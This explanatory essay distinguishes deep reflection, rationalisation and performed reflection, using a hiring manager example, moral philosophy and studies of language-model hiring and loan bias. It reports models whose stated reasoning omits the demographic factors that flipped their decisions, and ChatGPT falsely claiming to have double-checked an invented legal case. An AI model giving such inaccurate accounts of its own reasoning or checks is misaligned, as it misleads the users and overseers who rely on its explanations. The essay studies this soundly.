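# Deep reflection, rationalisation and performed reflection: how to tell them apart in people and in language models

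## One text, three ways of producing it

People reflect when they ask why they hold their views and whether they should keep them. In 1690 John Locke used the word "reflection" for the mind's notice of its own operations, and many philosophers since have held that reflection guides how people form beliefs. Psychologists have been warier of it. In 1908 Ernest Jones introduced the term "rationalisation" into psychoanalysis for inventing a reason for an act whose motive the person does not recognise. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also produce paragraphs that weigh both sides and end with "on reflection" when a user asks them to reconsider an answer. Reflection, rationalisation and performed reflection can all produce text that looks the same.

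Suppose a manager at a software company rejects a job candidate, and the personnel office asks her to reconsider. She writes a page in reply. She notes that the candidate has warm references and eight years of experience, but that his work sample contains errors and the team has no time to train anyone. She grants that the case is close, and ends by writing that on reflection the rejection stands.

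Perhaps she opened the work sample again before she wrote, because she remembered it as careless and wanted to know whether her memory was fair. She found the errors, but if the sample had been better than she remembered, she would have reversed her decision. This is deep reflection, which means examining one's own view and the grounds for it in a way that can change the view and later conduct.

Or perhaps she disliked the candidate from the first line of his résumé because of where he grew up and studied. She would never write that down, and may not admit it to herself. She searched the file for a respectable objection and settled on the work sample. This is rationalisation, a search for justifications steered by a preference for the conclusion. The source of that preference, called a distorting factor, is not good evidence for the conclusion and goes unmentioned.

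Or the personnel office requires a page like this for every disputed rejection, and she has written dozens. She knows the office expects some points for, some against and a measured ending, so she supplied them in ten minutes without reconsidering the question. This is performed reflection, meaning text or speech that resembles reflection but is produced to meet an expectation or fit a pattern, without any examination of the view itself.

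Three different processes can produce exactly the same text. In deep reflection the evidence guides the writing, in rationalisation a favoured conclusion does, and in performed reflection an audience does. We can distinguish them by asking how the text would have changed if the evidence, the favoured conclusion or the audience had been different.

| Suppose that... | Deep reflection | Rationalisation | Performed reflection |
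|---|---|---|---|
| the work sample was better than she remembered | She invites the candidate | She keeps the rejection and looks for another reason | She never reopened the sample, so nothing changes |
| she had no dislike of his background | Nothing changes | The same errors look minor, and she may well invite him | She writes the same page |
| nobody required a page | She still checks the sample | She still wants a justification, if only for herself | She writes nothing |

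We cannot infer from performed reflection how good the original decision was. The manager may have judged the candidate very carefully the first time and not reconsidered.

*Constructed Criteria* reports three experiments in which people behaved much like the manager who dislikes the candidate's background. Participants matched male and female applicants to jobs that carry a gender stereotype. They redefined the job's requirements to fit whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. A participant who did this could have written a sensible page about why the job needed those credentials. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's gender.

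Real texts are seldom produced by only one of these processes. A manager who sits down just to fill in a form may notice halfway through that the sample is better than she thought, and start to reflect. Another may check the sample honestly and let her dislike affect only the sentence about fitting into the team. Each process also comes in degrees. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes a man who would lean slightly towards a view on the evidence alone, but is moderately confident in it because he prefers it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis hesitate to call this full rationalisation, and they see no sharp line between his case and blatant ones.

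None of the three amounts to lying. A liar says something she believes is false and intends others to believe it. The rationalising manager accepts, at least while she writes, that the errors justify the rejection. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from their definition of rationalisation because it requires that minimum of sincerity. The manager who writes to satisfy the personnel office may also believe every sentence she writes. If she adds that she spent the morning rereading the file when she did not, she is lying, but she could have performed reflection without that lie.

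### The same page from a screening model

A language model could screen the applications instead of the manager. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) names LinkedIn and Indeed among the platforms that already deploy such systems. The model receives the job description, the résumé and the work sample, and outputs a rejection. When someone asks it to reconsider, it produces the same page as the manager.

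A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Because each new word becomes part of the input, a sentence about the work sample can alter the verdict that comes after it. The résumé also remains part of the input, so the candidate's name can affect the verdict directly, rather than through the sentences the model writes.

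Developers first set the model's adjustable numbers by training it to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing includes appraisals, memos and second thoughts, so the model can produce text that reads like reflection just by following their patterns. In the next stage, training by reward, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the training procedure shifts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A scorer who sees only the page can reward only what is on it, so if balanced paragraphs score well, training will produce more of them, whether or not the weighing in them affects the verdict.

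Many current models write a long reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains, above all in mathematics, coding and science, to "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to produce such intermediate steps. Users often do not see the raw text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it. An employer who reads the screening model's reasoning may therefore be reading only a summary.

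The same three histories are possible for a model. Its verdict may depend on the work sample, so that a better sample would have produced an invitation. It may depend on the candidate's name, while the chain of thought gives other reasons. Or the request to reconsider may lead the model to produce text in the familiar form of a reconsideration, with the verdict fixed from the start. Here, words such as "dislike" and "preference" mean only that some feature of the input reliably tilts the model's output away from or towards a conclusion. The argument does not require the model to feel anything.

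### Reasons, causes and counterfactuals

A reason for a decision is a consideration that counts in its favour, while a cause is whatever brought it about. The errors in the work sample are a fair reason for the rejection in every version of the manager's story. In deep reflection they also help sustain the decision, whereas in rationalisation they have little effect on it, even though the written argument is just as good. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that even a habitual rationaliser sometimes finds powerful reasons. So a reader cannot tell how a text was produced by checking whether its arguments are good.

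The reader needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different. For the manager this is mostly guesswork, because nobody can rerun her Tuesday morning decision with another candidate's background in the file. Researchers can test a model with an ordinary experiment, by changing one detail of the application, running the model again and comparing the results.

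Karvonen and Marks did this with real résumés, changing only the signals of race and gender. The models showed almost no gap in interview rates in a simple test that included instructions against bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. In a closer look at one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers found 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the demographic signal, and its written reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

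A model can weigh the same fact differently in its written reasons when its decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave a model two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

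One flipped pair proves little, because a model's output can vary from run to run. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted flips across 2,500 applications. If religion made no difference, about as many should go one way as the other, but the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and the researchers note that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper. For example, a screening model might favour clear writing without mentioning it, and for some jobs that would be fine.

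The direction of the bias can also differ between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, with 24,024 paired job postings for each. They found that the bias had reversed across model generations, and only one of the fourteen favoured White-sounding names. Findings about an older model are therefore an unreliable guide to what distorts a newer model's decisions.

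Besides experimenting on inputs, researchers can examine the model's internal activity, which is the long lists of numbers that its many layers compute between the résumé and the verdict. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these numbers, such as whether the applicant's name sounds like a woman's. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the verdict depends on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output.

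Karvonen and Marks made such a change. They averaged a model's internal activity over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race. They did the same for gender. While the model processed a résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps in interview rates always fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. This is good evidence that demographic information had been a cause of the decisions in the open models they could edit, versions of Gemma and Mistral, but it doesn't show how Claude works internally.

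### What a reader takes from the page

The personnel officer sees only the text, not the manager's memory or the model's internal activity, so she uses the reflection shown with the judgement to decide how far to trust it. That decision can have serious consequences. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in workplace uses of AI, cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased system chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the system, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

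Readers often miss what a piece of reasoning leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral verdict on an illustrated scenario and a chain of reasoning that the researchers had in most cases damaged on purpose. Readers flagged an error in 69% of the chains that contained a contradiction, but in only 39% of those that skipped a key premise or step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the correct flags were probably luck. Trust in the model was closely linked to agreement with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). A hidden motive should be even harder to notice than a missing premise, because leaving it out creates no gap in the argument.

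Palod and colleagues tested how the added text affects readers who cannot check the answer. They gave school leavers entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Readers who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. When the model's chain of thought was included, they accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that argued only for the answer, they accepted 74% and 58%. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of text raise acceptance regardless of correctness, but in these figures the chain of thought raised acceptance only for right answers.

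An explanation that argued both for and against the answer did best on wrong answers, at 47%, though with 25 people in each group a gap of seven points could easily be chance. If the benefit is real, it came from a text that had the same form as the manager's page but played no part in producing the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both the one-sided and the two-sided explanations afterwards. Readers found the chain of thought helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the one-sided explanation.

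## What makes reflection deep

The manager who reopened the work sample reflected deeply because what she found there could have changed her decision. Most of this definition comes from older work by philosophers on how people examine their own beliefs, how they come to endorse their own desires, and how moral judgements and principles can be used to correct each other. None of these philosophers set out to explain what makes reflection deep.

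### Attending to a belief

Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, starts by defining reflection as the capacity to direct attention to one's own beliefs. In a loose sense, people reflect whenever they solve a problem by working through things they already know, as in a puzzle about how many pizzas to order. In a narrower sense, people reflect when they have already made up their minds and then face a challenge to their belief, from someone else or from themselves. The manager does this when the personnel office asks her to reconsider.

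The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when a reliable ability, such as good eyesight or memory, leads her to a true belief. She has reflective knowledge when she also rightly sees that the belief came from a reliable source. Suppose the manager remembers errors in the work sample, and her memory for such things is good. She has animal knowledge of the errors even if she never thinks about her memory. Her knowledge becomes reflective if she asks whether she can trust her memory of a file she skimmed between two meetings, and has good grounds for thinking she can.

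Sosa considers reflective knowledge "more admirable". According to *Reflection and Agency in Reflective Knowledge*, he thinks it makes a person's beliefs fit together better and helps her defend them better. Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection usually makes beliefs more accurate. Either way, attention alone does not make reflection deep, since the manager could attend to her belief about the sample for an hour and only repeat it.

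### Endorsing a desire

People can also reflect on what they want. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, retells his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to crave the drug so that she can understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

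Frankfurt contrasts two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to act, but it does. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, Frankfurt concludes that such a person lacks freedom of the will and feels the lack. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

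The wanton shows that a person can deliberate carefully without examining their motives. The manager could work for hours on the wording of her rejection, anticipate every complaint, and never ask whether she wants her dislike of the candidate's background to affect the decision.

Christine Korsgaard turns that question into a test. In a passage that Nick Byrd quotes, she describes having a powerful impulse to believe something, stepping back from it, and asking "Shall I believe?" She treats impulses to act the same way. A desire gives a person a reason to act only if the person can endorse it on reflection. If the manager notices her dislike and cannot endorse it, even a strong dislike gives her no reason to reject the candidate.

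In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard finds a more general version of the test in David Hume. A person applies a capacity for making judgements to its own workings and sees whether the verdict is favourable. Hume thought that reasoning fails, because the longer people reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confident they become. He thought the moral sense passes, because people who learn that their moral feelings come from sympathy with others approve of that origin, and the feelings grow stronger. Both results can be disputed, but a test that a capacity can fail is more demanding than Nagel's bare attention.

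### Adjusting judgements and principles

Most beliefs and desires are connected to others. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that a rule of reasoning is justified if it fits the particular inferences people accept, and that people should give up an inference if it conflicts with a rule they are unwilling to drop. Neither the rules nor the inferences always take priority. A gambler who expects red after a long run of black may drop that expectation once he sees that it contradicts his belief that the spins are independent.

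John Rawls brought this procedure into moral philosophy in 1971 and named its end point reflective equilibrium. A person begins with her considered judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she should make these when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for principles that explain her judgements, and revises whichever seems weaker when the two conflict.

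Norman Daniels gives a medical example in an earlier *Reflective Equilibrium* entry for the same encyclopedia. Many people start out judging that hospitals must not ration treatment by race, and that rationing by age would be just as bad. Both judgements fit the principle that race and age are morally irrelevant traits, so neither should affect who receives treatment.

When people try the principle on more cases, they notice that everyone ages, while people do not change race. If a health service gives less to the old and more to the young, and applies this rule throughout everyone's life, it treats each person the same overall, whereas a rule based on race leaves some people worse off for life. The original principle did not account for this difference, so they replace it with one about inequalities between persons. Under the new principle, age rationing might be acceptable in some conditions,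 and they revise their judgement about it. Daniels calls such a result a moral surprise.

So far they have adjusted only their judgements about cases and the principles that cover them, which makes the result a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, they must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about people and society. Daniels does not take the age example this far.

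A critic might propose that hospitals should save as many years of life as possible. This also favours the young, but it would favour a healthy patient over a chronically ill one of the same age, which many people would reject. Another critic might object that the argument assumes fairness concerns whole lives. A patient of eighty who cannot get dialysis is worse off today than her neighbour, whatever care she received at thirty. To answer, someone reflecting on the rule needs a reason to compare whole lives. They also need facts, since people who are already old when the rule begins never had the extra care in their youth. Any of these considerations could lead them to change the principle again or return to their first judgement.

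Daniels adds a safeguard called the independence constraint. The background theories must have some support apart from the judgements they are supposed to test. If people believe that fairness concerns whole lives only because this makes age rationing look acceptable, the theory adds nothing, because they have counted the same judgement twice.

Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice some equilibria are wider than others. But revision has to be possible at every level. Brophy (2025) makes this point in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* about Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a language model to criticise and revise its answers using a written set of principles. The model uses the principles to correct its answers, but the process does not include revising the principles in response to a troubling answer.

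### A working definition

Reflection is deep when a person examines her own view and its grounds, the result depends on what she finds, and that result carries over into her later judgements and actions. Sosa, Frankfurt, Korsgaard, Rawls and Daniels each support part of this working definition, but none proposes all of it.

To reflect deeply, the manager has to examine her own view and the grounds she is relying on for it. She could spend a day reading research on whether work samples predict performance and still not ask whether her rejection rests on anything the research supports. If she asks only whether someone could make a good case against the candidate, she will probably find one and leave her dislike unexamined. Sosa supports this part of the definition because reflective knowledge includes a view of where a belief came from, and Korsgaard supports it because nobody can endorse or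 reject an impulse without first noticing it. Deep reflection doesn't require a complete account of what caused the view, which would be too much to ask of anyone.

The result has to depend on what she finds, because otherwise she could have skipped the examination and reached the same conclusion. Nagel describes an extreme failure from 2023. The lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real, and it answered yes. When he asked for its source, it replied with the words "Upon double-checking" and claimed that the case existed in legal databases. ChatGPT had made the case up, and the version he used had no access to those databases, so it could not have made the check it reported.

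Daniels supports this most clearly, since he keeps every judgement, principle and theory open to revision. In her account of Hume, Korsgaard adds that examining a view can strengthen it as well as undermine it. Reflection should therefore be able to lead someone to reject a view if its grounds are bad or keep it if they are good.

These sources give the weakest support to the requirement that the result of reflection carry over to later situations, although it is hard to do without. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that nobody has reached real equilibrium if their theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". If the manager concluded that "would not fit the team" was only a cover for her dislike, but rejected someone similar in the same words the next week, we would doubt that she had accepted her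 conclusion.

Lewis's standard is too strict if taken literally. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, points out that a person can commit herself to a new judgement while her old intuition persists. The manager may still feel a flicker of dislike at certain résumés, so her reflection should be judged by whether she stops letting that feeling influence her assessments.

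Frankfurt's unwilling addict suggests a similar allowance for action. He has concluded that he should not take the drug, but he takes it anyway. If he also throws away his supply and asks a friend for help, his conclusion has clearly affected his conduct, even though he still gives in to the craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will, so applying his example to reflection extends his view.

If the manager reflects carefully in the morning and resigns at noon, she will never judge another candidate, but her reflection was surely no shallower for that. The requirement must therefore concern what she would have done if another case had come up. Her later decisions are evidence of this, and often the only evidence anyone else has.

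### Hard cases

Reflection often ends by confirming the original view. The manager finds the errors she remembered and stands by the rejection. Her reflection can be as deep as reflection that reverses a decision, because a better sample would have changed her mind. Nagel adds that someone who explains her reasoning to others and meets no objection may legitimately become more confident. But an unchanged verdict is weak evidence of depth, since a manager who never opened the file would also have stood by the rejection.

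Reflection can also be deep when it starts from false premises. Imagine that a clerk has put another applicant's work sample in the file. The manager reads it closely, doubts her first impression, and would gladly have changed her decision. She wrongly rejects the applicant because of someone else's work, but her reflection was deep. In this respect the definition is less demanding than Sosa's account of reflective knowledge, which requires true belief. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who has defended reflective equilibrium, makes the related concession that someone can search conscientiously for an equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles.

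A snap judgement is harder to classify. Nagel describes intuitive answers that compress a pattern of sound reasoning the person once worked through in steps. An experienced manager might reject a sample within a minute because years ago she compared many samples with how their authors later performed. In that minute she applies the result of earlier reflection, which is what carrying over means, without reflecting on her view again. If someone challenges her, she can honestly go back over the old steps. But the grounds for her judgement may no longer hold. If software now catches the errors she learned to look for, she will discover that they no longer matter only if she examines her judgement afresh.

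Rumination shows the opposite pattern. The manager lies awake asking whether she is a prejudiced person, reproaches herself, feels terrible, and returns to the same thought until morning. The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes between observing an attitude as a fact about oneself and making up one's mind by considering the reasons for and against it. The manager only observes. She never opens the file or considers reversing the rejection, so her decision isn't open to change, even after hours of attention to her own mind.

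Someone who gives up his view as readily for a feeble objection as for a strong one is not reflecting deeply, even though he seems to have plenty at risk. The result depends on who spoke last rather than on what he finds. The definition already excludes this kind of revision, but whether a person gives way to good arguments and resists bad ones has to be measured separately.

Rechnitzer's study gives an example of a better revision. It reconstructs a 2008 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Thomson begins with the judgement that the bystander may divert it. This conflicts with her principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. She could restore consistency at once by dropping the judgement, but Rechnitzer argues that this would not be defensible,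 because the judgement has some credibility of its own and so far nothing outweighs it.

Thomson instead considers more cases, including one in which the bystander could also stop the trolley by steering it into himself. If he would not be willing to do so, she argues, he cannot decently sacrifice the workman. If he would be willing, he still cannot demand the same sacrifice of the workman, who has no duty to make it. Thomson reverses her original judgement only after this argument seems to show that no bystander may divert the trolley onto the workman. Rechnitzer defends the reversal but finds that the resulting position is not yet justified, partly because Thomson does not support it with background theories or compare it with alternatives.

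These cases show that deep reflection doesn't require length, emotional tone, self-criticism or a change of mind. One look at the sample may be enough, so length is a sign of depth only when the question is hard enough to need time. Strong emotion is a poor sign even for hard questions, and Rawls discounts judgements that people make while upset. Self-criticism is common in deep reflection because people who examine their grounds honestly often find faults in them, but someone whose grounds are good has little to criticise. She only needs to be willing to find a fault. She must also be able to change her mind, but she doesn't have to change it on any given occasion. If she never changes it over many serious challenges, we have some reason to suspect that she can't.

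### Coherent prejudice

The main objection to endorsement and equilibrium is that a consistent bigot could pass both tests. Suppose the manager believes that people from the candidate's region are careless. Her principle is that the firm should hire careful people. She remembers past employees from the region as careless because she noticed their mistakes more than anyone else's. She is calm and has nothing to gain. Her judgements fit her principle, and she endorses her dislike because she thinks it shows a good eye for quality. Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare, two utilitarian critics of Rawls, objected that making beliefs coherent cannot justify them if they had no credibility to begin with.

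The same complaint applies to endorsement. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* imagines someone whose most urgent desire is to spend his evenings howling at the moon, and observes that this desire could still be arbitrary. Korsgaard discusses an older version from Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher who influenced Hume. Hutcheson considered a moral sense that approved of malice. Most people would deplore it, but they would be judging it by their own moral sense, and a malicious one could presumably approve of itself.

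Hutcheson replied that people can judge a moral sense by its own standards, by benevolence towards others, or by self-interest, although they cannot step outside all three at once. A malicious moral sense that passes by its own standards may still fail by the other two. This does not help with everyone. Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who cheats only when doing so benefits him and causes no wider damage. He argued that most such people would come to dislike themselves, because people come to share others' disapproval of them, even when they only imagine it. But he admitted that he could offer little to convince a man who felt no reluctance to cheat.

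Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the objection is strongest against the narrow form. In a wide equilibrium, the manager's beliefs must also fit what she knows about her staff and about human judgement. Company records might show that employees from the region make no more mistakes than others. The experiments in *Constructed Criteria*, where participants redefined a job's requirements to suit the applicant they favoured, would give her a reason to distrust her sense of quality. Given this evidence, she could no longer keep all her beliefs. The independence constraint matters because performance reviews she wrote herself would just reflect her prejudice.

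Defenders mostly resist excluding prejudiced judgements at the start, because people need theories to decide which judgements are prejudiced, and those theories should be examined too. Strict filters can also remove useful judgements. Rawls suggested discarding judgements that people make with hesitation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone on the far right who feels a hesitant sympathy for equality. If he discards it, he loses the judgement most likely to correct his others.

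Brandt proposed basing principles on desires that have survived criticism by facts and logic alone, without relying on moral judgements. Daniels answers that the society that shaped our moral judgements also shaped those desires. The manager's dislike could survive Brandt's procedure as easily as her moral judgements survive Rawls's.

The reply from wide equilibrium is good but limited, because a theory affects the outcome only if the person accepts it. The manager can dismiss the records as unreliable. The encyclopedia compares someone with an unshakeable belief in random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who may follow every procedure and still reach an absurd result. Peter Singer argues that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to empty. Scanlon accepts much of this, but notes that no one using the method may treat a class of judgements as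 settled in advance.

That restriction separates two kinds of prejudiced manager. One has an explanation ready for any record, so nothing she finds could change her view. Her beliefs may be coherent, but her reflection is not deep. The other would change her mind if she saw good records, but her firm keeps no records and all her colleagues agree with her. She can reflect deeply and still be prejudiced. More reflection on the same material may not help her, but other people might. Rechnitzer recommends letting others challenge one's position because the outcome of reflection depends so much on which cases and principles a person happens to think of.

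## What rationalisation is, and whether it is always a fault

The manager who has an explanation ready for any record is rationalising, even though she offers reasons and may sincerely accept them. Most people who use that word mean it as a criticism, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis explain. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defends a process of the same name and argues that it usually improves people's beliefs. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they apply the word to partly different things.

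### A favoured conclusion and a biased search

According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, rationalisation begins when a distorting factor makes a person favour a conclusion for which the factor is not good evidence. The factor then biases her search for reasons, including her sense of which reasons are good enough. She sincerely endorses the justification she finds, but that justification does not mention the factor.

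In their main example, a woman named Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller mistakenly gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices immediately and thinks she got lucky. She tells herself that a man who can't hand out correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers. As she walks away, she adds that he sold her wet papers last week and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen another customer keep the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

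Dana wants the money, so she favours the conclusion that she may keep it, although her wanting it is no evidence that keeping it is permissible. Her desire also lowers her standards, so she accepts a string of excuses that she would reject from anyone else. If her standards had not dropped, she would not be rationalising, since a person can want a conclusion and still judge the reasons for it fairly.

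Dislike, and not only self-interest, can distort a person's reasoning. Mitchell, a graduate student, has to read Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. He loathes the opaque style and the authoritarian tone he thinks he detects, and he does not fully understand the book. The first commentary he finds is harsh, and he adopts its arguments at once. He would happily swap them for other harsh arguments, but he never considers a more charitable reading. Mitchell gains nothing if Kant is wrong, and his reasons may come from a competent scholar.

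The third example looks similar but is not rationalisation. Suppose an ice cream manufacturers' group publishes a study showing that people who eat large amounts of ice cream live three years longer. A sensible reader expects the study to be poor, looks for the flaw, and decides on fairly slight evidence that the researchers must have assigned healthier people to the ice cream group. She favoured a conclusion in advance and looked for evidence to support it. But the group's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust its study, so her reasoning involves no distorting factor.

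Whether someone is rationalising therefore depends on whether the source of their preference is good evidence, and people can disagree about that. Mitchell might argue that obscure writing is a sign of confused thinking, which would make his dislike of the style some evidence against Kant. Schwitzgebel and Ellis stipulate that it is not good evidence. The manager could similarly claim that people from the candidate's region really are careless. We would need to know whether she has good grounds for that claim before deciding whether she is rationalising.

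In an earlier paper, *What is rationalization*, Schwitzgebel (2007) compared two simpler accounts of how people rationalise moral conclusions. On the "goal" account, people rationalise when they reason in order to justify a conclusion. On the "predetermination" account, they rationalise when non-moral influences ensure that they will reach the conclusion almost regardless of how good the reasons are.

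Someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to ask a co-worker on a date, and hopes it is, wants to reach a particular conclusion. But if he would have accepted a no, his answer wasn't predetermined. An admirer of communist revolution may sincerely want to reject a revolutionary act if it is wrong, yet be too enchanted to consider the question fairly. Schwitzgebel first thought the admirer was the better example of rationalising, but conceded that it wasn't a great case after a reader objected that this was just bad reasoning. The later definition combines the two ideas: the person sets out to support a conclusion, and a distorting factor makes her less sensitive to the quality of the support.

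While preparing the paper with Ellis, Schwitzgebel also proposed that a person rationalises a claim if she believes it, she tries to justify it so that her belief appears rational, she comes to accept the justification as her grounds, and the real causes of her belief are very different from those grounds. This definition includes the mismatch between stated and real reasons but not a distorting factor.

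Without one, the definition seems too broad. A mathematician might believe a theorem on a hunch and later find a good argument for it. Schwitzgebel replied to such cases that once the argument convinces her, it becomes a cause of her belief, so the fourth clause no longer applies. That reply does not help with the ice cream reader, who would distrust the study even without the flaw. If she mentions only the flaw to her friends, her stated grounds differ from the main cause of her belief. The published definition excludes her because her distrust is reasonable.

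### Two diagnostic tests

Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two counterfactual tests for rationalisation. Test A is whether you would have stayed about as confident if the reasons you gave had not been available, either by finding other reasons or by giving up on justifying your view. Test B is whether those reasons would still have seemed good enough to support that much confidence if you had no preference for the conclusion. Someone who would have stayed confident without the reasons, and would not have found them sufficient without the preference, is probably rationalising.

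Dana fits this pattern. If the newspapers had been dry, she would have pointed to the seller's foolishness or to what everyone else does. She would not have accepted any of these excuses if another customer had pocketed the money.

The manager who dislikes the candidate's background fits it too. If the work sample had no errors, she would be just as sure and would look for another objection. The same errors would seem minor to her if she didn't dislike the candidate's background.

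Both tests apply to her confidence as well as her decision. Without the dislike she might still reject the candidate, but only after hesitating. In that case the errors can explain the rejection but not her certainty.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests diagnostic because they can help detect rationalisation but do not define it. Test A misses rationalisers who cannot keep a conclusion without some excuse. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that even highly motivated reasoners may abandon a conclusion if they cannot find a minimally plausible case for it. Dana might have found no excuse for keeping the bill and handed it back if the newspapers had always been dry, the seller had been known for his care, and she had just watched another customer return extra change. If so, her confidence in the original story depended on having excuses, even though she was rationalising.

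Test B misses people who happen to find excellent reasons. The manager, for example, might search the file for any respectable objection and discover that the candidate copied his work sample from someone else. She would have rejected anyone for that, so the reason would have satisfied her even if she hadn't disliked him. But her search was biased, and she would have accepted a much weaker reason.

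The tests can also give a false positive, as with the ice cream reader. She would still think the study was poor without the flaw she cites, and she would not have accepted such slight evidence of a flaw without her prior suspicion. Both results suggest rationalisation, but her suspicion is reasonable. The tests can show whether a preference led to the conclusion, but we have to judge separately whether the preference rests on good evidence.

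### Lying, self-deception and confabulation

A rationaliser, unlike a liar, must accept her own justification, at least weakly and for a time. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, makes this distinction less clear by arguing that rationalisers are a kind of pretender.

The argument starts from two examples given by the philosopher Adam Elga. His friend Daria believes in astrology. When Elga shows her studies against it, she admits that they are strong evidence but keeps her belief because it makes her happy. Elga himself accepts research showing that most people overrate themselves, and he lowers his opinion of himself while he thinks about it in his office. By the time he makes dinner, he has gone back to his old opinion.

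Daria keeps her belief whatever the evidence, and Elga follows the evidence only while he is paying attention to it. A rationaliser differs from both because the evidence always constrains her, but only partly. The manager cannot just say that rejecting the candidate makes her happy, so she has to find a reason in the file. To explain this, D'Cruz suggests that rationalisers act as if the truth guided them, although it influences them only indirectly.

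In a later commentary on Cushman, D'Cruz adds that some rationalisers stop pretending when they have enough to lose. A scientist who dismisses her critics as unable to grasp her original ideas may start listening to them when her tenure case approaches. Perhaps she never fully believed what she was telling herself. But D'Cruz accepts that other people come to believe their own stories and are then no longer pretending. Both kinds of rationaliser can have the weak sincerity that Schwitzgebel and Ellis require.

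Self-deception overlaps with rationalisation but differs from it in two ways. First, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceiver seems at minimum to acquire and keep a false belief, against the evidence, because of some motive or emotion. A rationaliser's conclusion may be true, as it is when the manager discovers the copied work sample. Second, a self-deceiver need not offer any reasons. For example, a husband who never asks himself whether his wife is faithful can deceive himself without constructing an argument.

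Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes confabulation from rationalisation mainly by purpose. People confabulate to explain themselves when they do not know why they acted, and they rationalise to justify themselves. In one experiment, shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, and they explained their choice by citing features such as the knitting. They had no stake in the right-hand pair being the best, so any sensible explanation would have been enough.

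Rationalisation and confabulation often occur together. Jefferson imagines walking past a beggar in icy rain and then seeing a friend stop to give him money. To avoid the thought that she was uncaring, she might decide that the beggar would only have spent the money on drugs. If she says this was why she gave nothing, she is confabulating as well as rationalising. If she instead admits that she was cold and did not want to dig out her wallet, but adds that giving nothing was right anyway, she is honest about her motive but could still be rationalising her belief that she acted well.

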